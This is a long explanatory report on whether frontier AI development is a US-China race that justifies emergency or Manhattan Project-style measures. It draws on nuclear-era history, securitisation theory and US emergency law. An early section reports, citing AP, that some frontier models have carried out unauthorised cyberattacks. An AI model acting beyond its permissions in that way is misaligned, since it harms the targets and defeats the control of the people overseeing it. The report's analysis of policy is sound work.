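# Treating frontier AI as a strategic emergency: the arguments for and against the race framing

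## What is being claimed, and by whom

Since about 2017, a growing number of American officials, company heads and analysts have described AI development as a race between the United States and China. Some of them want the US government to treat the race like a war, with huge public contracts and priority access to scarce supplies. Others, including some of the people who build AI, think racing itself is the danger.

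### The technology in question

The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and about the companies that build them. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Developers train very large mathematical models on text, code and images, which takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. This processing power is called compute. Current frontier models solve long, multi-step problems on their own and write internal code, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

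Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. (Confusingly, since 29 September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as its official name for all AI, down to the humblest chatbot.)

AI research is itself cognitive work, so an AI system that could do it might speed up its own improvement. If a system could propose changes to a model, write the code, run the experiments and read the results as well as human researchers do, thousands of copies could work at once, and the better model they produced would do the next round better still. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, treats this as true almost by definition, since a system that beats people at general problem-solving also beats them at AI research. Tegmark is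 president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. His argument covers what such a system could do but leaves open how fast it would improve, because experiments also need time and chips, and data centres take time to build. A lead of a few months could become enormous if this process is fast, but whoever is behind can catch up if it is slow.

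### Three claims that share a vocabulary

People who talk about "the AI race" can mean at least three different things, and much of the confusion comes from sliding between them.

The mildest claim, the competition claim, is that AI is an important field in which countries compete for income, influence and military strength. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models (2026) is a good example. American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compared this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Small rural carriers in America kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen worry about dependence, and the first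 heading in their recommendations is to build an American alternative. The competition claim doesn't require a finish line, since a country can lose ground one year and win it back later.

The race claim adds that one side will win, the other will lose, and the result will last. Its advocates disagree about what counts as winning. Some say it means reaching AGI first, because they think the first country to get there will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", that is, on American chips, cloud services and models (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea). Sacks's definition is closer to gaining market share than to reaching a milestone first, so it may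 just be a more emphatic version of the competition claim.

The emergency claim is that the race is so close and so consequential that it justifies wartime measures. Someone who already accepts the race claim would also have to believe that the finish is near, that ordinary budgets and markets will not reach it in time, and that wartime measures would do more good than harm.

Many people accept only part of this argument. The House chairmen could be right about Chinese models in American companies even if AGI never arrives. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, serves an administration that constantly talks about winning, yet Transformer quotes him calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". People can also call AI an emergency without endorsing the race. Senator Bernie Sanders said in early December 2026 that AI development should count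 as a national emergency, AP reported, and he wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

### How the claim grew

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a Google program, beat the top Chinese player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators have called the defeat their "Sputnik moment", according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the goal of making China a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.

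American defence circles noticed the Chinese plan at once. In a sponsored magazine article, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States faced a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. The American alarm was therefore a reaction to a Chinese plan that was itself partly a reaction to an American program.

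Congress had meanwhile set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its executive director wrote in the commission's 2021 *Final Report* that its mission was to maintain the American advantage in AI. According to Transformer, the commissioners asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Someone who accepts the competition claim and takes the military side seriously can support all of these measures.

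ChatGPT came out a month later and changed the debate. According to Transformer, three ideas then took hold in Washington: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas make competition a race with a deadline. The article is hostile to the race framing and relies partly on other outlets' reporting, so its account of who persuaded whom deserves some caution, though the sequence of events is easier to check. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a widely read essay arguing that the free world's survival depended on reaching AGI before the Chinese Communist Party.

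### The Review Commission's proposal

Five months after that essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) took a similar position. The USCC is a bipartisan advisory panel that Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, and it has no power to spend or legislate. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), sent on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations and marked ten of them as the most important. The first on the list was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on the whole document, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly each of them supported this recommendation.

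The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign funded, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top grade in a system for prioritising government orders. A supplier must fill DX-rated orders before its other orders. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, published by Reuters on the day of the announcement, that the commissioners named no investment strategy.

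Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said in an interview that the government would work through contracts with AI companies, as he thought it had done for the atomic bomb and the Apollo programme (Axios, *US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He left the details to the executive branch. His description sounds more like a very large procurement programme than a secret government laboratory.

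The Commission's definition of AGI oddly combines two different targets. It describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match a competent professional at everything and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematician alive. The second target is most of the way to superintelligence. Since the programme's whole purpose is to reach AGI first, it would help to specify which target it means.

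The USCC's main reason was first-mover advantage. It argued that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour and reap the economic benefits far into the century. Kuiken added that China may at any moment turn out to be further along than Americans thought, and that they should assume this without waiting for confirmation from the intelligence agencies. DeepSeek's R1 model, which startled Washington in January 2025, made this seem prescient. But the argument would apply to almost any technology and any capable rival, and it supports better intelligence at least as well as it supports a crash programme.

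The evidence in the Commission's chapter is mostly about AI in general. Some of it shows a determined competitor:

- One estimate put China's state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion, and a new state-backed fund had since raised another $47.5 billion.
- Huawei claimed that its Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models, though outside analysts found the improvement smaller than advertised.

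The rest shows the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and models, and a think tank's study put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. The commissioners did not claim in the chapter's key findings that China had a programme to build AGI, though this does not prove there was none. Those findings support the competition claim well and the claim of a race to AGI rather poorly, yet the commissioners recommended an emergency-level response.

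Tegmark answered within a day. He called an AGI race a "suicide race", because nobody knows how to control AGI and competitors in a hurry will have no chance to find out. He also complained of technical confusions in the report, and there is at least one: the commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (ChatGPT launched on GPT-3.5). The error is embarrassing in a document about AI policy, but unlike the control problem, it has no bearing on whether AGI would matter. When Axios asked about control, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one, and that there were risks to confront along the way. That is a reasonable answer to who should have AGI, but it doesn't address whether anyone could control it.

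The proposal does not seem to have led to legislation. The closest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*. It resembles the proposal mostly in that comparison. Its purpose is to use AI for science, and there is no sign that it grew out of the Commission's idea. The mission does have funding, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 federal agencies. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the mission has 26 goals, while the Manhattan Project had one.

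In its 2025 report, the Commission put a different recommendation first, a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commissioners also applied the first-mover argument to quantum technology and called for another sweeping initiative, as described in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In March 2026, Commission researchers restated the AGI definition in the glossary of USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), but the paper focused on a more practical concern. Cheap open models spread through Chinese factories, the factories produce data, and China may build an advantage that way even if controls on training chips succeed.

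### Who stands where

Four camps have formed around these claims, with a fair amount of traffic between them.

Aschenbrenner and the Review Commission of 2024 favor racing for AGI with strong government backing. Sacks, Krishnan and the chipmaker Nvidia favor competing by spreading American technology as widely as possible. So does Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who has offered the United States to other governments as their "global partner of choice", a phrase in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. A third group wants the United States to stay ahead of China but to slow the frontier so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known member, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, is an example of how people change position. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of allies to scale up quickly while denying rivals advanced chips, but by the autumn of 2026 he was asking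 for a slower pace.

The last camp rejects the framing. Some of its members think Americans have misread what China is trying to do, as Transformer's article argues. Tegmark thinks AGI is a trap and would instead build "Tool AI", meaning systems that strengthen industry, medicine or defence without becoming AGI. But he recommends this as a way to reinforce American leadership for generations. So the competition claim persists even in this camp, and the disagreement is over the other two claims.

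### The position in December 2026

President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the AI industry, which he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market. He has also appointed a head for a new Super Intelligence Force. In September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP reports that he has encouraged "self-policing". Several of the executives who signed the accord have asked for a slower pace.

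The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that Trump and Xi Jinping have since met again, in Shenzhen, days after the Review Commission published its 2026 report. The rivalry continues alongside the diplomacy. In November the Commission's staff noted, in a bulletin listed on USCC's *Research* page, that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, a kind of restriction the United States has more often imposed on China.

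Democrats take control of Congress in January. In a September poll cited by AP, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Some Republicans have joined Democrats on bills to slow its development. Other proposals would set federal safety standards, require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, or oblige companies to keep a working "kill switch". Lawmakers have not agreed on which of these to pass or whether federal limits should override state laws, and Trump can veto any bill they pass.

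## Race, arms race or ordinary competition: the nuclear comparison

Whether AI justifies emergency measures depends partly on what kind of contest AI development is. In a race, competitors want the same prize, and only the first to cross the finish line gets it. In an arms race, rival states build up military power in response to each other. There is usually no finish line, so a state can get ahead but can't win for good. Economic competition has no finish line either, and both sides can gain from it, since a country that loses a market to a better foreign product also gets to use that product.

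The distinction affects how much a government should spend to move faster. In a race where second place is worth nothing, it can sensibly spend heavily to finish a month sooner. In an arms race, the same spending may only prompt the rival to spend more. In ordinary economic competition, waiting and copying may be cheaper.

### Three older contests

Britain and Germany were in a naval arms race from about 1897 until the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every other battleship, and the many older battleships that made up Britain's lead lost much of their value. Germany started building ships of the new type too, and the contest for the larger fleet largely restarted. Neither government could name a number of ships that would end the race.

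The Moon race comes much closer to a race in the strict sense. In 1961 President Kennedy set a goal that anyone could check, to land a man on the Moon and bring him home safely by the end of the decade, and the Soviet Union later had a secret programme with the same aim. The prize was mostly prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, one of which describes prestige as a motive in the rivalry over AI too. The Moon race also shows that a contest can have a clear finish line even when winning changes rather little, since the American landings stopped in 1972 and the Soviet Union remained a superpower for almost two more decades.

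Competition over electricity was economic. Companies fought bitterly over patents and standards. Countries that electrified early gained an industrial advantage, but none "won" electricity, since latecomers still got electric lights and motors.

### Where AI fits

Parts of AI fit each definition. Armed forces want AI for weapons, intelligence and planning, and they watch their rivals, so an arms race in military AI is plausible and may have begun. Hatz finds that scholars accept this but tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Some say "technology race" instead.

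Most of the everyday contest is over customers, so the third definition fits it best. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that military language makes every Chinese gain look like an American loss and distracts governments from finding a useful place in the production networks that AI depends on. This is good advice for most countries. But it won't persuade someone who thinks a single system will soon be able to out-think everyone else's scientists and generals, because that person believes the race can be won.

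AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives the clearest argument that AI has no threshold like the one for nuclear weapons. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even a crude old bomb transforms its position. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, as it does for engines or aircraft carriers. But the article concedes that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. This is a large concession, because many advocates of racing have superintelligence in mind. The remaining disagreement is about how the technology will develop, which a definition of "race" cannot settle.

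Even if the race has a finish line, a crash programme helps only when researchers know what to work on. In their 2020 paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas explain this using a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can split it into parts and work on them all at once. In 1932 the American government could have spent 40% of national income on nuclear physics and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists could list the sub-problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives, and more money could speed up work on each. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway". They thought AI had probably not reached it, but allowed that it might have. They also allowed that AGI might depend on one unpredictable discovery, in which case there would never be a runway and a crash programme would be mostly wasted.

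Part of Levin and Maas's evidence was that no AI laboratory had funding of even a few billion dollars a year. That is no longer true, so by their own test investors now think the runway is in sight. Investors can be wrong, and so can governments. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what people would now call AGI, and it badly misjudged how near the goal was. Levin and Maas's more worrying point is that governments may be willing to cooperate while AGI looks remote, then suddenly lose interest once they think money can get them there.

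Some people would call AI development a race whatever the technology does. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* argues that whether the label fits depends on whether you think the United States and China are in an existential struggle. If you do, any advantage matters, and you hardly need a finish line to call it a race.

### The company race and the state race

The word "race" also covers two contests with different competitors. American companies compete with each other for customers, investors and researchers, while the United States competes with China. If OpenAI releases a new model a month before Anthropic does, America's position against China barely changes.

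The remedies differ too. The American government could make all American companies take the same precautions, so that none would lose business to a less careful American rival. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so they would have to rely on agreements and on ways of checking that the other side was keeping them.

The race between AI companies would continue even without China. Transformer notes that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

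In September 2026 public debate confused the two contests. Amodei called on his own industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face stricter rules. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, adding "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Trump. The question was mainly about American companies, but he answered about China. His answer could still be a good one if slowing down at home would let China overtake the United States, but that claim needs evidence.

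### The case against the nuclear comparison

Advocates of racing, advocates of inspection and opponents of AI development all compare AI with nuclear weapons, so the comparison can't do much to support any of their positions. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have instead cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for supervising AI. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* likens AI developers to Herman Kahn, the strategist who assured Americans that most survivors of a nuclear war could lead normal and happy lives.

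The historian Adam Tooze thinks the nuclear comparison is too comforting. He argues that people frightened of the future look for a story from the past and tend to choose one that turned out all right. They talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. The main difference he sees is in political economy, meaning who pays and who profits. The people in charge of AI are businessmen, and Tooze says in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" fuel the technology.

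In the Arabic version of his column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), Tooze describes the bomb project as a model of state-run industrial policy that opened an era of government-funded research in large universities. Frontier AI came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when much research and development had moved from public budgets to private ones. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash, and then Wall Street joined in. Tooze acknowledges that profit also played a part in the nuclear arms race. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, much of it with contractors who worked to keep Washington on alert. But the government was the only customer for a bomb and could cancel the order, whereas AI companies have millions of customers.

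Winding down AI might cause a stock market crash, which gives a government a reason unrelated to China to continue. Tooze passes on a remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused one.

Gibbons, writing in the national security publication War on the Rocks, compares who makes the decisions. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch. The head of a frontier AI company can decide to release a model that might harm millions, although the harm would come later, when other people misused it. She cites two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful, improvable tool to the public. She finds the comparison useful mainly as a warning about giving one person that much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and she sees similar unease about the company heads.

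Nuclear technology is also narrow, and its ingredients are scarce. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of whatever chips a developer has. AI Frontiers uses these points to argue against non-proliferation treaties for AI. They are an equal problem for advocates of racing, because if rivals can always get the ingredients, a lead won't last unless something decisive happens during it.

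Finally, AI capabilities are hard to count. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, other countries can fairly easily notice large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists. An AI model is software, and once a developer releases it openly, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. This difference is real, but countries did not always count nuclear weapons well either. The two best-known American mistakes about a rival's strength, discussed below, were both about nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them.

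### What the comparison is still good for

AI and nuclear weapons do differ, but Hatz's review suggests that the differences matter less than critics suppose, because much of the research she covers doesn't assume that AI resembles the bomb. Some of it borrows concepts for describing how rivals behave, some studies policies that failed, and some shows that governments once took very radical ideas seriously.

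The Baruch Plan illustrates all three. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international organisation should control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, on one reading because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. One study in Hatz's review concludes from this that a rival won't regard an agreement as fair if it freezes the other side's advantage. The lesson isn't specific to nuclear technology, and anyone who proposes that the United States should get well ahead in AI before inviting China to sign rules should consider it.

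In another study in the review, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He infers that the key ideas behind advanced AI would also leak, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety research. AI may be easier to steal than the bomb was because it can be copied as a file, so if anything he understates the problem.

The politics are similar too. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* revisits the magazine's coverage from 1945 and finds scientists warning of catastrophe, officials promising prosperity and rival powers unwilling to slow down.

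### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that a bomb might be possible. Several physicists in America were refugees from Hitler and had good reason to fear a German monopoly on such a weapon. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter in August 1939, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved a serious programme.

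By June 1942 Germany had decided against a crash programme of its own. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists on the project thought a bomb would take three or four years, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). That was too late to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. The article says Hitler made the decision in June, which slightly oversimplifies what happened. The German army had given up running the project earlier that year for much the same reason, and a small research effort continued until 1945.

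In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Allies had not been confident of this until then, and even afterwards the Americans kept checking. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) describes how Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for American intelligence, sat in a Zurich conference room on 18 December pretending to be a physics graduate. He had come to hear Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and to judge whether a bomb was close.

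That autumn, a British colleague told Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, that there was no German bomb to deter, so Rotblat left. No other scientist resigned for that reason.

The Diff, a finance and technology newsletter, summarises an engineering history by Brian Potter that gives several reasons why the Manhattan Project continued. The war with Japan was still going on, the organisation had its own momentum, and nobody wanted to have spent unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing to victory. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

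The Bulletin's article argues that the project hastened the arrival of nuclear weapons, which were never needed to deter Hitler. But it also says that the scientists were surely right to push for the bomb given what they knew in 1942. That seems correct, and the case for Roosevelt's decision in 1941 is even stronger, because Germany had not yet ruled out a bomb. Even a one-in-ten chance of Hitler getting one first would have justified a great deal. Continuing the project after the end of 1944 is much harder to defend, because the original reason for it had disappeared and almost nobody involved seems to have treated this as a reason to stop.

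### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. With enough ICBMs, the Soviet Union might have been able to prevent retaliation by destroying most American bombers on the ground.

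Daniel Ellsberg, who was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled that in secret estimates from 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. By his account, the new intelligence estimate of 1961 put the Soviet total at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate from September of that year, however, gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Either way, the Soviet force was a small fraction of what the Americans had feared, and smaller than their own.

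Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In the United States, the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy were more sceptical but had less influence. Because the evidence was secret, few outsiders could challenge the estimates.

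Eisenhower gave long-range missiles top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so people go too far when they blame the missile gap for the whole American ICBM programme, as they sometimes do. The supposed gap helped to justify building more missiles faster, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The build-up continued after his own officials learned that the gap did not exist.

A similar "bomber gap" had caused alarm a few years earlier. American intelligence predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had about 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total. Soviet leaders made the same sort of mistake in the 1970s, when they assumed that the United States would cheat on the new treaty banning biological weapons, although President Nixon had shut down the American programme. Partly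 because of this assumption, they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### When the rival really is running

Fear of a rival is sometimes justified, as it was for Americans who feared a Soviet atomic bomb after 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small wartime project into a crash programme, with a great deal of help from spies, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American sceptics had expected this to take a decade, but it took four years.

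The Soviet programme was also largely a response to the American one, which suggests that a country racing against an imagined rival may create a real one. Being first didn't bring lasting dominance, either. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years but could not use it to stop the Soviet Union from getting them. An AI that rapidly improved itself might give its owner a greater advantage over four years than a small stock of bombs did, so advocates of racing would say that the nuclear precedent doesn't apply here.

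It is more useful to ask what governments could have looked for at the time than to conclude, with hindsight, that they should have been more sceptical about Germany and less sceptical about the Soviet Union.

Crash programmes need people, factories and materials on a scale that is difficult to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed, while reading journals in a library, that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. Similar reasoning suggests that Germany was not close to having one. Heisenberg was still giving talks in neutral Switzerland in December 1944, which would have been unlikely if he had been leading a project that was about to win the war. Germany also had nothing like the enormous plants that the United States had built to enrich uranium and make plutonium.

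Photographs were the best evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and Khrushchev's public statements were misleading. The first Soviet ICBM was so big that it needed railway lines and large fixed launch pads, which were visible from above. American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and within about a year the United States no longer believed there was a missile gap.

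The Soviet bomb is a harder case. By the late 1940s the Soviet Union was mining uranium intensively in eastern Germany and had taken German scientists home to work on the bomb, so there was little doubt that a programme existed, but this did not show how far along it was. The Americans learned of the first test from radioactive dust that one of their aircraft had collected over the Pacific.

Similar signs exist for AI. Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that a secret American or Chinese crash programme would at least have produced persistent rumours, because AI research was so open. Leading researchers might also suddenly stop publishing, or a government might buy far more chips and electricity than its known projects need. Large data centres show up in satellite images about as well as launch pads did, but the images don't reveal what the chips inside are training or whether the algorithms have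 improved. The American government could therefore be fairly sure whether China was building on the scale of a crash programme and still have a poor idea of how good China's best secret model was.

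## What emergency action and mobilisation would mean

A government that cannot tell how good its rival's best model is may decide to assume the worst. It could then do anything from giving a speech to seizing a company. People who want to treat AI as a national emergency seldom say how far they would go. The law makes some of these steps very easy and others nearly impossible.

### How an issue becomes an emergency

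Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of this process, which they call securitisation, in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Somebody presents an issue as a threat to survival, and an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. To analyse a case, you ask who is speaking, what they say is under threat, who has to accept the claim, and which extraordinary measures would follow.

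The theory is about persuasion, so you can't use it to judge whether a threat is real. American officials securitised both the Soviet bomb, which was real, and the missile gap, which wasn't. In the theory, a speech on its own is only an attempt, or "securitising move". It succeeds if the audience becomes willing to let the speaker break rules that would normally apply, even if the speaker never breaks them.

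President Trump, who has the authority to give federal agencies orders, launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order opens by claiming that "America is in a race for global technology dominance", in the text reproduced by Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). Dominance is a much lesser stake than survival, and the passage doesn't explain what would happen to Americans if they lost it. Comparing the mission to the Manhattan Project makes the stakes feel like those of a world war without any argument that they are.

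The audience depends on the measure. Agencies have to obey the Genesis order, Congress has to supply the money, and companies can decline to take part. The order contains hardly any extraordinary measures. Trump told the Energy Department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for AI-assisted science, list at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days, and show the platform working on one of them within 270 days, all subject to available funds. A president could do the same for cancer research, so under the theory the order counts as ordinary government, despite its wartime language.

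The Review Commission's 2024 proposal was a more serious securitising move, because its multi-year contracts and top-priority orders would have put AI ahead of other public business. But Congress, its audience, did not act on it.

The administration has also played down the dangers of AI. When Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, he wrote of its "limitless opportunities", and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the new name as an attempt to improve the technology's public image. The order changes nothing else of substance, since the legal definition stays the same until someone writes a new one. That month he told a technology conference that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. He presents losing the race as dangerous but the technology as safe,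 and a public that believed both would accept emergency measures to speed AI up but not to control it.

### What the law allows

The possible actions run from declarations, which cost almost nothing, to a government takeover.

| Action | Main legal power | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a priority | The president's control of the executive branch | January 2025 order on AI "dominance" |
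| Coordinate agencies | The same | Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 |
| Waive or shorten permits | Emergency exceptions in environmental laws | Energy emergency, January 2025 |
| Fund development | Spending laws passed by Congress | Genesis Mission |
| Compel companies to report, produce or give priority | Defense Production Act; Federal Power Act for electricity | Biden's reporting rule of 2023, since revoked |
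| Take over development | No general power; a few laws on seizing plants | None in AI |

In January 2025, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Officials can tell from such a declaration which arguments are likely to win, though it does not force any company to do anything. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed from Trump's declaration.

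The president can declare a formal national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which doesn't define "emergency". The declaration does little by itself, but it lets him use powers that Congress has granted in more than a hundred other laws, as long as he names the ones he is using. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can pass a resolution to end one sooner, but he can veto it, so in practice Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

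The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the main law for compelling companies. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done more than fifty times. The Act lets the president put government orders at the front of a supplier's queue, the power behind the Review Commission's "DX rating". It also lets the president pay for new factories and demand information from industry.

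President Biden used the information power in October 2023 to require developers to tell the government about very large training runs, how they protected the resulting models, and what their safety tests had found. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed a new one that asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Its stated policy is to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026), and one clause rules out "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Eastern Mirror, *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration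 was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled". He has a point, though cooperation is now voluntary rather than required by law.

A takeover would be much harder. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do it. Congress has passed some narrower laws, including one that lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but these were plainly designed for factories. Most of a frontier AI company's value lies in its models, its chips and a few hundred people who know how to build the next model. The government could seize the models and chips, but the researchers could resign. A takeover would therefore need a new act of Congress, compensation for the owners, and cooperation from the staff. If the staff were willing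 to cooperate, the government might not need to seize the company.

### The energy emergency

The United States has come closest to using emergency law for AI in its policy on electricity. On 20 January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, saying that the energy supply was inadequate and that demand from new technology would make this worse. The declaration didn't mention AI by name, but three days later he told the World Economic Forum at Davos that AI would need about twice as much electricity as the country then had, and he would use emergency powers to approve power plants for data centres quickly.

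This time extraordinary measures followed. Trump told agencies to look for emergency exceptions in environmental and wildlife law. In April 2025 the Interior Department said it would finish full environmental reviews of some energy projects in about 28 days, instead of the usual process of up to two years. Senate Democrats had tried to end the emergency in February but lost the vote 47 to 52.

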